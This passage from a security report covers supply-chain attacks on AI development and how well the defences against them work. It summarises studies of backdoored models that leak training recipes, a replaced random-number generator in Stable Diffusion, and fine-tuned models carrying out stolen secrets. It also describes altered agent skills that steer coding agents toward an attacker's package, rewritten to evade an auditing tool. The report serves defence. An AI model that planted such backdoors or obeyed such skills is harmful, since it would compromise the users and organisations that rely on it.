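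If the attacker can only send questions to the model, the extension trains it to answer certain odd questions with code words. For example, the answer "willow" to a question about a notebook entry stands for a particular learning rate. Nine questions were enough to recover the whole recipe. This version needs an extra round of training in which the code words make up 5% to 15% of the data, and somebody watching the length of the run might notice the extra time. The paper probably also overstates the recipe's value, because it compares the stolen settings with randomly drawn ones, and a competent engineer would start from better settings than those.

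None of five malware scanners identified the extension as malicious, but this is limited evidence of stealth because the researchers found no public scanning rules for this type of malware. A scanner for backdoored language models also did not flag the models that carried a hidden recipe. The researchers ran most of the experiments in Python scripts, then built the extension for the widely used ONNX Runtime and got matching results with one image classifier and two small language models.

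The paper cites the LiteLLM compromise as evidence that such attacks are realistic, but dates it to 2024 instead of March 2026. The compromise is only a partial precedent, because the malware stole credentials and, as far as anyone knows, didn't alter any models. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) had already described attacking models through their dependencies, using innocuous-looking code that makes a model less robust.

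### A replaced random-number generator

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from a grid of random numbers and turn it, step by step, into a picture that fits the user's prompt. With one common method, the picture *x* depends only on the model's weights *W*, the starting grid *z* and the prompt *c*:

*x* = *f*(*W*, *z*, *c*).

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on the random numbers that a diffusion model uses. The attacker gets code onto the victim's machine through a malicious package, an altered container image or a script from a model hub. The code replaces the function that supplies the random numbers, without changing the model's weights or training data.

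The researchers tested three versions of Stable Diffusion with their official weights. When the user entered a prompt that the attacker had prepared for, the model produced the attacker's exact picture in all 100 trials for each version, scoring 1.00 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Without the attack, pictures from the same prompt scored about 0.18 on the two older versions and 0.40 on the newest.

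The attack was much weaker when the attacker did not know the prompt. The similarity was then 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the starting grid was truly random. The attacker can therefore influence the picture in such cases but not choose it, although the paper's abstract says that the attack works "independently of the user's prompt".

The safety filter in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is supposed to block sexual and other unsafe pictures, let through 98% to 100% of the attacker's unsafe pictures. An attacker can generate many pictures in advance and keep one that the filter misses.

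### A matching hash and the wrong picture

A design studio downloads the official Stable Diffusion weights and confirms that their hash matches the published value *h*. The studio's staff often use the prompt "a photo of a cat sitting on a windowsill".

The attacker has the same public weights and tries this prompt with a thousand different starting grids. One of them, *z*\*, gives a picture that closely resembles another company's advertisement. The attacker then hijacks an update to the studio's image library, so that the library always supplies *z*\* instead of fresh random numbers. Whenever somebody at the studio enters the prompt, the result is

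*x* = *f*(*W*, *z*\*, *c*),

which is the attacker's picture. If the studio checks the weights again, it still finds that hash(*W*) = *h*. The check is correct, because nobody has changed the weights, but the picture also depends on *z*, which the hash doesn't cover. A signature on the model would be valid for the same reason.

The studio could check the library as well, which helps if it has the hash of a clean version. But if the attacker published the update from the maintainer's real account, the registry lists the malicious version's hash, so the check passes too.

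You et al. overstate their case in calling the attack "inherently undetectable", because the studio could detect it by running the same prompt twice. The two cats would normally differ, so identical ones would reveal the attack. As a remedy, the researchers propose a hardware device that produces random numbers from quantum effects and feeds them straight into the image generator. The device stopped the attack, but they concede that the operating system's own source of randomness would also defeat the versions they tested. Malicious code that can replace one function could presumably also replace the one that reads the device.

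*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar gap in the files that come with a model. Existing integrity checks rarely cover text files such as prompt templates and configuration data. In the attack it describes, someone re-uploads a harmless model with its weights unchanged but its metadata and wrapper (the code that surrounds the model) altered.

### Secrets that leave with the finished model

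Companies sometimes fine-tune a public model (train it a little further) on private data, using machines without an internet connection. Malware on those machines can't send anything out, so Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, used the model itself to carry the secrets.

In one experiment, the attacker writes the program code that comes with a model. Some models on Hugging Face can't load without such code. When a company fine-tunes the model, the code detects text that looks like an access key or a phone number and trains the model to repeat it in answer to a numbered query. Once the company has put the fine-tuned model online, the attacker sends the queries one after another. Each answer includes a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from one the model made up.

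In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on data containing planted secrets. The attack recovered over 98% of the secrets character for character and did little harm to the model's normal performance. It works only if the company runs the supplied code and later lets outsiders query the model. The first condition is common, since nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run such code, but many companies never offer their fine-tuned models to outsiders.

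### Coding agents that choose the attacker's package

Coding agents now install some software themselves, which gives malicious code a way onto the machine. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an altered skill, an instruction file that agents load, could make a model choose an attacker's package for an ordinary programming task. They named the package awesome_request, after the popular Python library requests.

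A plain instruction to prefer this package worked in 7% of tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and 88% with the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers then used other language models to improve the wording, which raised the rates to 79% and 100%. A language model wrote these tasks. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the improved skills succeeded in 21% to 72% of cases, depending on the model and the age of the questions.

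For these results, the researchers optimised the skills only for success, not for stealth, although the paper presents them as hard to spot. The attack never worked when they removed the package's name from the skill or disguised it heavily. A reviewer who checks every package named in a skill would therefore have a good chance of catching the attack.

Automated scanners did worse. None of three static scanners, which read the file without running it, rated the skills above low risk. Only one of four auditing tools based on language models or agents caught them. A sandbox that ran the skills and monitored their behavior also caught them. The researchers then used the tools' feedback to rewrite a skill for one model. The auditing tool no longer flagged it, and the sandbox lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious, but the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 66%.

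Liu and colleagues tested open models, not commercial agents, and looked at the package names in the generated code. They didn't measure how often an agent would install the package.

### What agents notice before they install

Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, measured installations by giving agents a freshly copied Python project and asking them to set it up, without mentioning security. The attacker had changed only ordinary project files, such as the instructions or the list of requirements. The researchers counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything.

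The table covers four of the twelve scenarios, one of them in two versions, and six of the nine combinations of model and harness tested. A harness is the program that passes the model's commands to the computer.

| Harness and model | Name without its hyphen (azurecore) | Version 99.0.0 from a second registry | Unknown registry on the same machine | Unknown registry on the web | Version with a known security hole |
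| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
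| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 2 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |

The agents were much better at spotting a wrong name than a wrong source. This weakness matters for abandoned addresses, where the name is usually right and only the owner has changed. The harness also mattered. In a larger test with identical files, Opus 4.8 caught the registry on the same machine in 9 of 30 runs under Copilot CLI, compared with all ten under Claude Code. When it refused, it had downloaded and unpacked the package without installing it and found code that collected access keys.

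The column for version 99.0.0 is the closest to a test of a suspicious new release. The project needed one package from a private registry, which also offered pytest, a common testing tool, with an absurdly high version number. Some agents may have avoided it by luck, since Bagmar and Saraf found that models that split the installation into separate commands did so to prevent package conflicts, not out of suspicion.

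Prompting a model to check for a danger helps only with that danger. A prompt to check sources did not reduce the use of vulnerable versions, but a prompt to check versions raised Sonnet 4.6's refusals on one package from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10. In another test, Sonnet installed a malicious package in all ten runs. It identified the package every time the user then asked for a quick security review, but the malicious code had already run.

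Newer models may do better. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, studied a different problem, testing whether agents using Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash choose outdated versions with known security holes. With Python and JavaScript packages, the agents never did. In all 61 runs that declared the expected package, they allowed the newest release straight away.

Sharma and colleagues built a tool that blocks every version of a package except the latest. It keeps out older versions with known vulnerabilities, but it would let in a newly hijacked release. Bagmar and Saraf report that malicious versions of LiteLLM were downloaded over 119,000 times in under three hours. While the malicious release was the latest on PyPI, a tool like Sharma's would have rejected the last clean version and recommended the malicious one.

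In all 60 runs, both agents referred to GitHub Actions (ready-made steps for build pipelines) by a moving label such as "v4", without looking up the current version. Whoever controls the label can change what the pipeline runs.

DeepSeek's suspicions were sometimes misplaced. In 11 runs it treated the tool's advice to use a newer version as a possible attack, and in one it described a genuine version 7 as nonexistent because the release was newer than its training data. In another run it checked the suggested versions against GitHub's records and accepted them. This is a much better test than whether a version is familiar, because the training data contains neither genuine nor malicious releases that came out after it was collected.

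None of these experiments tests whether an agent notices that a package has a new owner or that an abandoned server address has become active again. The harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested had no automatic check for either. In one of their scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 under Copilot CLI never recognised the attack. When it didn't install the malware, this was because it had wrongly concluded that the attacker's registry was offline.

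### Why not just steal the passwords?

An attacker who can run code on a training machine can usually copy its access keys within minutes, so altering a model may seem like a lot of trouble for little gain. Reading training settings such as the learning rate from memory may seem similarly unnecessary, since malware that can do so can probably also read the script that sets them. The known malicious AI packages targeted credentials and computing power, which suggests that real attackers see it the same way.

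This reasoning holds only if the malware can send out what it steals. On a closed network it can't, but the company may still release the finished model, and both *(A)iSpy* and the fine-tuning attack use the model to carry information out.

Tampering can also outlast the malware. A company can revoke a stolen key, but uninstalling a malicious extension doesn't clean a model already trained with it, and every copy of that model has the same backdoor. In the *(A)iSpy* experiments, the recipe hidden in the weights survived up to 200 further passes through clean training data. The code words survived five passes and began to fade after ten. The attack on the random-number generator leaves nothing in the model, so reinstalling a clean library ends it.

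The claim that tampering is harder to notice has weaker support. The malware scanners had no rules for this kind of attack, and nobody has tested these methods against a security team that was looking for them. But a company that suspected tampering would have trouble confirming it, because even two untampered training runs give different weights.

A backdoor is also of little use unless the attacker can later reach the model and benefit from a wrong answer. A criminal whose package is installed on thousands of strangers' machines can rarely count on that. Tampering makes more sense for a spy or competitor targeting a particular laboratory, especially one that keeps its training machines offline.

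## How well the defences work

The malicious code in those experiments is harmless until it reaches a machine that trains or runs models. Most defences try to keep it from getting there, but none covers every route. Watching for expired email domains protects a publisher's account but not its build pipeline. Waiting a week before installing new packages does not protect against a discontinued desktop program whose old update address now belongs to a criminal.

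### Closing abandoned names

PyPI has the best-documented defence against account takeovers through lapsed domains. Since June 2025, it has no longer trusted an email address, or sent password resets to it, once its domain enters the redemption period, when only the old owner can restore the domain. *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (PyPI, 2025) reports that PyPI had stopped trusting more than 1,800 addresses by August, about 1,500 of them after the first round of checks.

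PyPI looks up each domain at least every 30 days. An expired domain spends 35 days in redemption and the five-day wait that follows, so PyPI should normally detect the expiry before anyone else can register the name. These checks would probably have stopped the 2022 ctx attack.

The 1,800 addresses can't be counted as 1,800 prevented attacks, because accounts active since the start of 2024 also need a second login step, and nobody knows how many of the domains an attacker would have bought. PyPI also doesn't react if a domain is transferred without expiring, because it assumes that both sides agreed to the transfer. But an agreed sale can also be dangerous. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention an attacker who bought the company behind a WordPress plugin with over 20,000 active installations and then published versions containing a backdoor.

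npm seems to leave this check to its users. Vanderlee and Carrera advise companies to look up the email domains of npm maintainers themselves, and the suspected domain takeover behind the node-ipc attack came eleven months after PyPI had begun its checks.

How often a service rechecks domain ownership makes a large difference. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues compared two ways of linking a domain to a cryptocurrency wallet in the same naming system. With the older method, which checks the domain once, about 24% of the links were still in place after the domain's registration had ended. The newer method checks on every use and leaves no stale links, but a link stops working as soon as its domain record disappears. For a registry like Maven Central, they suggest a yearly check, because most domains lapse around an anniversary of their registration.

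Amazon took over almost all of the buckets that watchTowr had registered and stops anyone else from registering them, but that covers only about 150 names. On 12 March 2026, AWS introduced a broader protection by offering bucket names that no other customer can reuse (*Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets*, 2026). AWS can't rename existing buckets, so a publisher who wants this protection has to create a new bucket, copy the files and change every reference, including those in programs that users have already installed.

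AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces* recommends keeping the old bucket indefinitely, even if it's empty. This costs little and prevents anyone else from registering that bucket name. The guide also suggests monitoring the old bucket until requests stop, then keeping it for about another 14 days. That wait would be too short if the bucket were then deleted, since requests for Emscripten's installers continued for more than nine years.

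GitHub permanently retires only names that enough people use. Besides heavily copied repositories, it retires those with more than 100 uses in build pipelines in the week before the owner gives up the name, and public container images with more than 5,000 downloads. GitHub limits retirement because it may inconvenience users, according to its *Repo-jacking explained* (2024). Schmidt and colleagues' tests showed that these thresholds leave many established projects unprotected. Li and Gao report that the names of deleted accounts become available again after 90 days. This gives an owner time to reconsider but doesn't protect a script that someone runs for years.

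Hugging Face also lets strangers register the names of deleted accounts. It doesn't release the names of inactive accounts, according to a reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, so it is safer for an author who stops publishing to keep the account than to delete it. Google's daily scans for models with missing authors protect Google's customers, but not people who download directly from Hugging Face.

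Even a permanent ban on reusing account names would not stop attackers from taking over the addresses of some deleted web applications on Hugging Face. An application's web address joins the account name and the application name with a hyphen. If the user "anna" deletes an application called "chat-demo", someone who registers the account "anna-chat" can create one called "demo" at the same address. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deleted applications in 30 days. It also found 152 websites that embed Hugging Face applications, nine of which still pointed to a deleted application that an attacker could replace this way. The true number is probably higher, because ordinary search engines don't index the code that embeds an application.

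### Proving where a file came from

Provenance records are meant to expose uploads that bypass the publisher's normal build pipeline. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, measured how common these records are among packages with regular releases. On npm, 51% of popular packages and 26% of randomly chosen ones had signed records. On PyPI, about 40% of sampled packages had one for at least one release. Comparable signatures covered only 5.9% of sampled releases on RubyGems, the Ruby registry, and 0.1% on Maven Central.

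These records help only if somebody checks them. Since November 2025, the JavaScript package installer pnpm has offered an optional rule that blocks a version if the evidence of its origin is weaker than an earlier version's. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had switched the rule on, then ran it on 41 past malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17 of the releases, in five attacks. The packages in the other seven attacks had never been published with such evidence, so the rule had nothing to compare.

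Attackers could also have got past the rule in 15 of the 17 cases by adding evidence of their own. For example, if a package's earlier versions had only a provenance record, the rule would accept a record from the attacker's own repository. A stricter rule could also compare the signer's identity, which includes the branch or version label of the source code. Santos-Grueiro found that comparing the full identity raised an alert for 76% of packages with at least two such signatures, and that leaving out the branch and label reduced this to 14%.

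The rule also blocks some legitimate releases. Of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 would not install. One old release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these failures. It fixes a security hole, but a maintainer published it by hand, without a provenance record.

Trusted publishing removes the need for permanent upload keys like those the attackers stole from LiteLLM in March. Hugging Face (2026) introduced an equivalent for models on 8 June, which lets a build pipeline publish to the hub without a stored token. If a laboratory publishes only this way and has deleted its old publishing token, an attacker who steals that token from a laptop or a log cannot use it.

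Neither defence works against an attacker inside the pipeline. TanStack's malicious packages had valid records because the attackers' code ran inside the project's real release job. Santos-Grueiro also counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers released through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule flags none of them.

Package registries have been slow to adopt The Update Framework, which splits signing among several keys. PyPI accepted a plan for it, PEP 458, in 2020 but had not put it into service five years later. However, npm and PyPI do depend on the framework indirectly, because their provenance records rely on Sigstore, a signing service that uses it to distribute its root keys.

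In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models. The publisher lists the hashes of all the files in a model's folder and signs the list. If a configuration file or wrapper script is later changed, verification fails even if the weights are untouched. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue this way, but it is unclear how many models on public hubs have such signatures. Users also have to know whose signature to expect, because the new owner of an abandoned account can sign a malicious model with a valid key.

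### Pinning, internal copies and restricted networks

Pinning works against more points of attack than any other measure here. A project that requests a file by a hash it chose before the attack is protected whether the attacker controls the domain, the account or the build pipeline.

Pinning a version number gives weaker protection because the files under that number can change. The ctx attacker uploaded a malicious file under the number of a release from 2014. Vanderlee and Carrera report that PyPI has blocked this since July 2026 by rejecting new files for any release older than 14 days. On GitHub, version labels can still be moved to different code. *Dependency cooldowns* (2026) describes how the attackers behind the Trivy compromise forced altered code into existing versions, so a project pinned to a version label could have picked it up.

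A pin also has to cover indirect dependencies. In January 2026, researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated an attack on a script that declares one dependency without a version. When a reviewer reads the script, the dependency is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, which the unchanged script downloads on its next run. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) applies this to the skills that AI agents load, and points out that no review at installation could detect the attack. A lockfile, which records the exact version and usually the hash of every dependency, prevents the attack with almost no extra effort.

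Hashes suit files that shouldn't change, which excludes much of the web. In a study of website scripts cited by So and colleagues, only 3% had fixed content. Datasets that list web addresses have the same problem to a lesser degree, so a team that wants to repeat a training run needs its own copy of the data.

Teams that keep an internal copy of a model also no longer depend on who owns the account it came from. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks group that ran the tests on Google's and Microsoft's platforms, recommends scanning important models and then storing them in-house. It also advises teams to search their code for model names, including in default settings and comments. A mirror that automatically copies every new release doesn't provide this protection, because it copies malicious releases too.

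Restricting outgoing traffic can stop malware from sending out what it finds, though it doesn't prevent infection. Both LiteLLM attacks sent credentials to newly created domains, which a training machine limited to a short list of permitted addresses could not have reached. The list has to be strict, though. The torchtriton malware hid stolen files in DNS lookups, and the backdoor in the October LiteLLM release took its instructions from GitHub, which many companies allow. The laboratory attacks that hide information in a finished model don't need a network connection.

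Network logs alone reveal little about an attack. Tan and colleagues re-created seven supply-chain attacks, including one with a backdoored model, and recorded them in 11 kinds of logs and monitoring data. The most informative single source showed fewer than 40% of the attack steps. Combining two well-chosen sources improved the reconstruction by a factor of about 1.6.

### Waiting before installing a new version

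With a waiting period, often called a cooldown, an installer ignores any version younger than a set age, which gives others time to find any malware and have it removed.

There is good retrospective evidence that waiting periods work against attacks through package registries. In the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. None of the others lasted longer than two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as seven. A smaller review by William Woodruff, an early advocate of waiting periods, found that eight of ten attacks had lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

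Both samples contain only attacks that somebody discovered, so they over-represent short ones. Santos-Grueiro's sample also leaves out the ctx attack, which took PyPI ten days to end.

Let *d* be the time until somebody withdraws a malicious version, and *w* the waiting period. A program that checks regularly will install the version when it reaches age *w*, if it is still on offer. The wait therefore protects the user only if

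*d* < *w*.

The malicious version of axios was available for under 3 hours, so it would have been gone before anyone who waited seven days to update could install it. The same wait helps much less against a hijack that goes unnoticed for seven months, as Sogou Zhuyin's did. It delays the malware by only seven days, which leaves the attacker about 203 of the 210 days, or 97% of the period.

| Case | How long the malware was available | One-day wait | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
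| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Up to 2.5 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| axios | Under 3 hours | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| torchtriton | About 5 days | Delayed | Delayed | Blocked |
| ctx | About 10 days | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed, if the first malicious version stayed up |
| Sogou Zhuyin | At least 7 months | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed |

The last row overstates how well the defence works against hijacked update servers. A package registry records when each version arrived, so an installer can work out its age. But whoever controls a hijacked update server writes the manifest and can give the malware any date.

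Until recently, few projects used waiting periods. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had set a waiting period, most often seven days, and none of the 135 had removed it entirely. Many had added it only after a security checker warned them, which suggests that defaults matter more than advice.

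Dependabot has since made a three-day wait the default for ordinary version updates (Willison, 2026). pnpm now waits one day by default, but it accepts a newer version if no older one fits the project's requirements. Users who want the wait strictly enforced have to set the period themselves.

The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes also arrive later. A team that waits seven days leaves a newly fixed vulnerability open for another week, during which attackers can study the fix. The usual solution is to exempt known security fixes from the wait. Dependabot, for example, applies its waiting period to routine updates but not to security updates. A team can also review an urgent release and exempt it by its exact version number. Exempting the whole package would let the next malicious release through as well. The 41 releases suggest that three days is a reasonable compromise for a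 model server exposed to the internet. An isolated training cluster can wait longer.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns depend on other people getting hurt, and calls this "free-riding on the pain and suffering of others". *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) says that past attacks took place when attackers expected quick updates, and doubts that waiting would work as well if everybody did it.

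In a forum discussion of *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, an advocate of waiting periods replied that scanning companies, not victims, had detected the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. The October LiteLLM attack fits this reply, since a researcher at a security company reported it 27 minutes after the upload. Scanners can examine a public package even if nobody has installed it. They are less likely to catch malware that stays inactive for longer than the usual wait, and attackers would have more reason to write such malware if everyone waited. The free-rider objection is therefore a plausible prediction, but the evidence so far supports waiting.

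Waiting also does not protect a team from accidental flaws in versions that are already old enough to install, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out, so the team still has to update.

### Retiring software

The publisher is best placed to keep an update server's domain from lapsing. A domain usually costs $10 to $20 a year, so Sogou could have kept its typing program's update domain for decades for a few hundred dollars. A publisher that doesn't want the responsibility can give the domain to an organisation that runs sinkholes, as Eye Security did with the Time4Popcorn addresses.

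The publisher should also release a final version that no longer checks for updates and tells users that support has ended. Eye Security's own update showed that this can work. But some computers stay switched off for months and miss it, so the publisher still needs to keep the domain.

Deciding what to do with the signing keys is harder. If the publisher destroys them, no thief can use them, but nobody can repair a serious flaw discovered later. Keeping them offline allows an emergency repair if a named person looks after them and the last version still accepts updates. A publisher that sells the product should hand over the keys only if the buyer will maintain it. The WordPress plugin case shows that a buyer with full rights can do as much damage as a thief.

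### Legal duties at the end of support

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most commercial software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must fix security holes for a support period that is generally at least five years. They must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends and, where technically feasible, show users a notice when it does. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after release, or until the support period ends if that is later. A manufacturer that is about to close and can no longer meet its duties must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

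The ten-year rule comes closest to requiring manufacturers to maintain an update server, but it covers only the availability of the files. A manufacturer could move its updates to a new address and let the old domain lapse, even though old copies of the software still contact it, and still comply with the rule.

Most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027 and apply to products placed on the market from then on. The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and also cover older products. A manufacturer now has 24 hours to give a first warning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe security incident. The Act's preamble gives malicious code in an update channel as an example of a severe incident. Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of consumer connected devices to state how long they will provide security updates, but it sets no minimum period.

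These laws will help least with the software most likely to be abandoned. The EU Act largely exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which would include a volunteer's package like ctx. A company that has dissolved can't report anything or renew a domain.

### An order of priorities for an AI team

This order puts the methods that attackers have already used against AI tools ahead of those that researchers have only demonstrated.

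1. Keep permanent keys away from machines that install outside packages, and revoke any key that leaks. Four of the six attacks on AI development tools collected credentials, and the October LiteLLM attack began with a key that had remained valid for more than four months after its exposure.
2. Pin packages, container images, build steps and models by hash. Pinning protected users of the official LiteLLM image in March, yet only 12% of the applications in one study specified a model version.
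3. Wait at least three days before taking a new version, with a reviewed exception for urgent fixes. That would have stopped 40 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed.
4. Limit outgoing traffic from training machines to a short list of addresses. Both LiteLLM attacks sent stolen credentials to domains that no training job needs.
5. Remove discontinued programs from developers' computers, and switch off updaters that don't verify signatures. The Notepad++ and Sogou Zhuyin attacks both relied on weak updaters, and Ollama's Windows updater has a similar flaw.
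6. Search code and documentation for model, bucket and domain names that no longer have an owner, and never release the team's own. Unit 42 found thousands of projects with reusable model names, although no attack through one is publicly known.
7. Check provenance records and model signatures where they exist. pnpm's rule flagged only 17 of the 41 malicious releases, and a valid record says little if the attacker is inside the pipeline.
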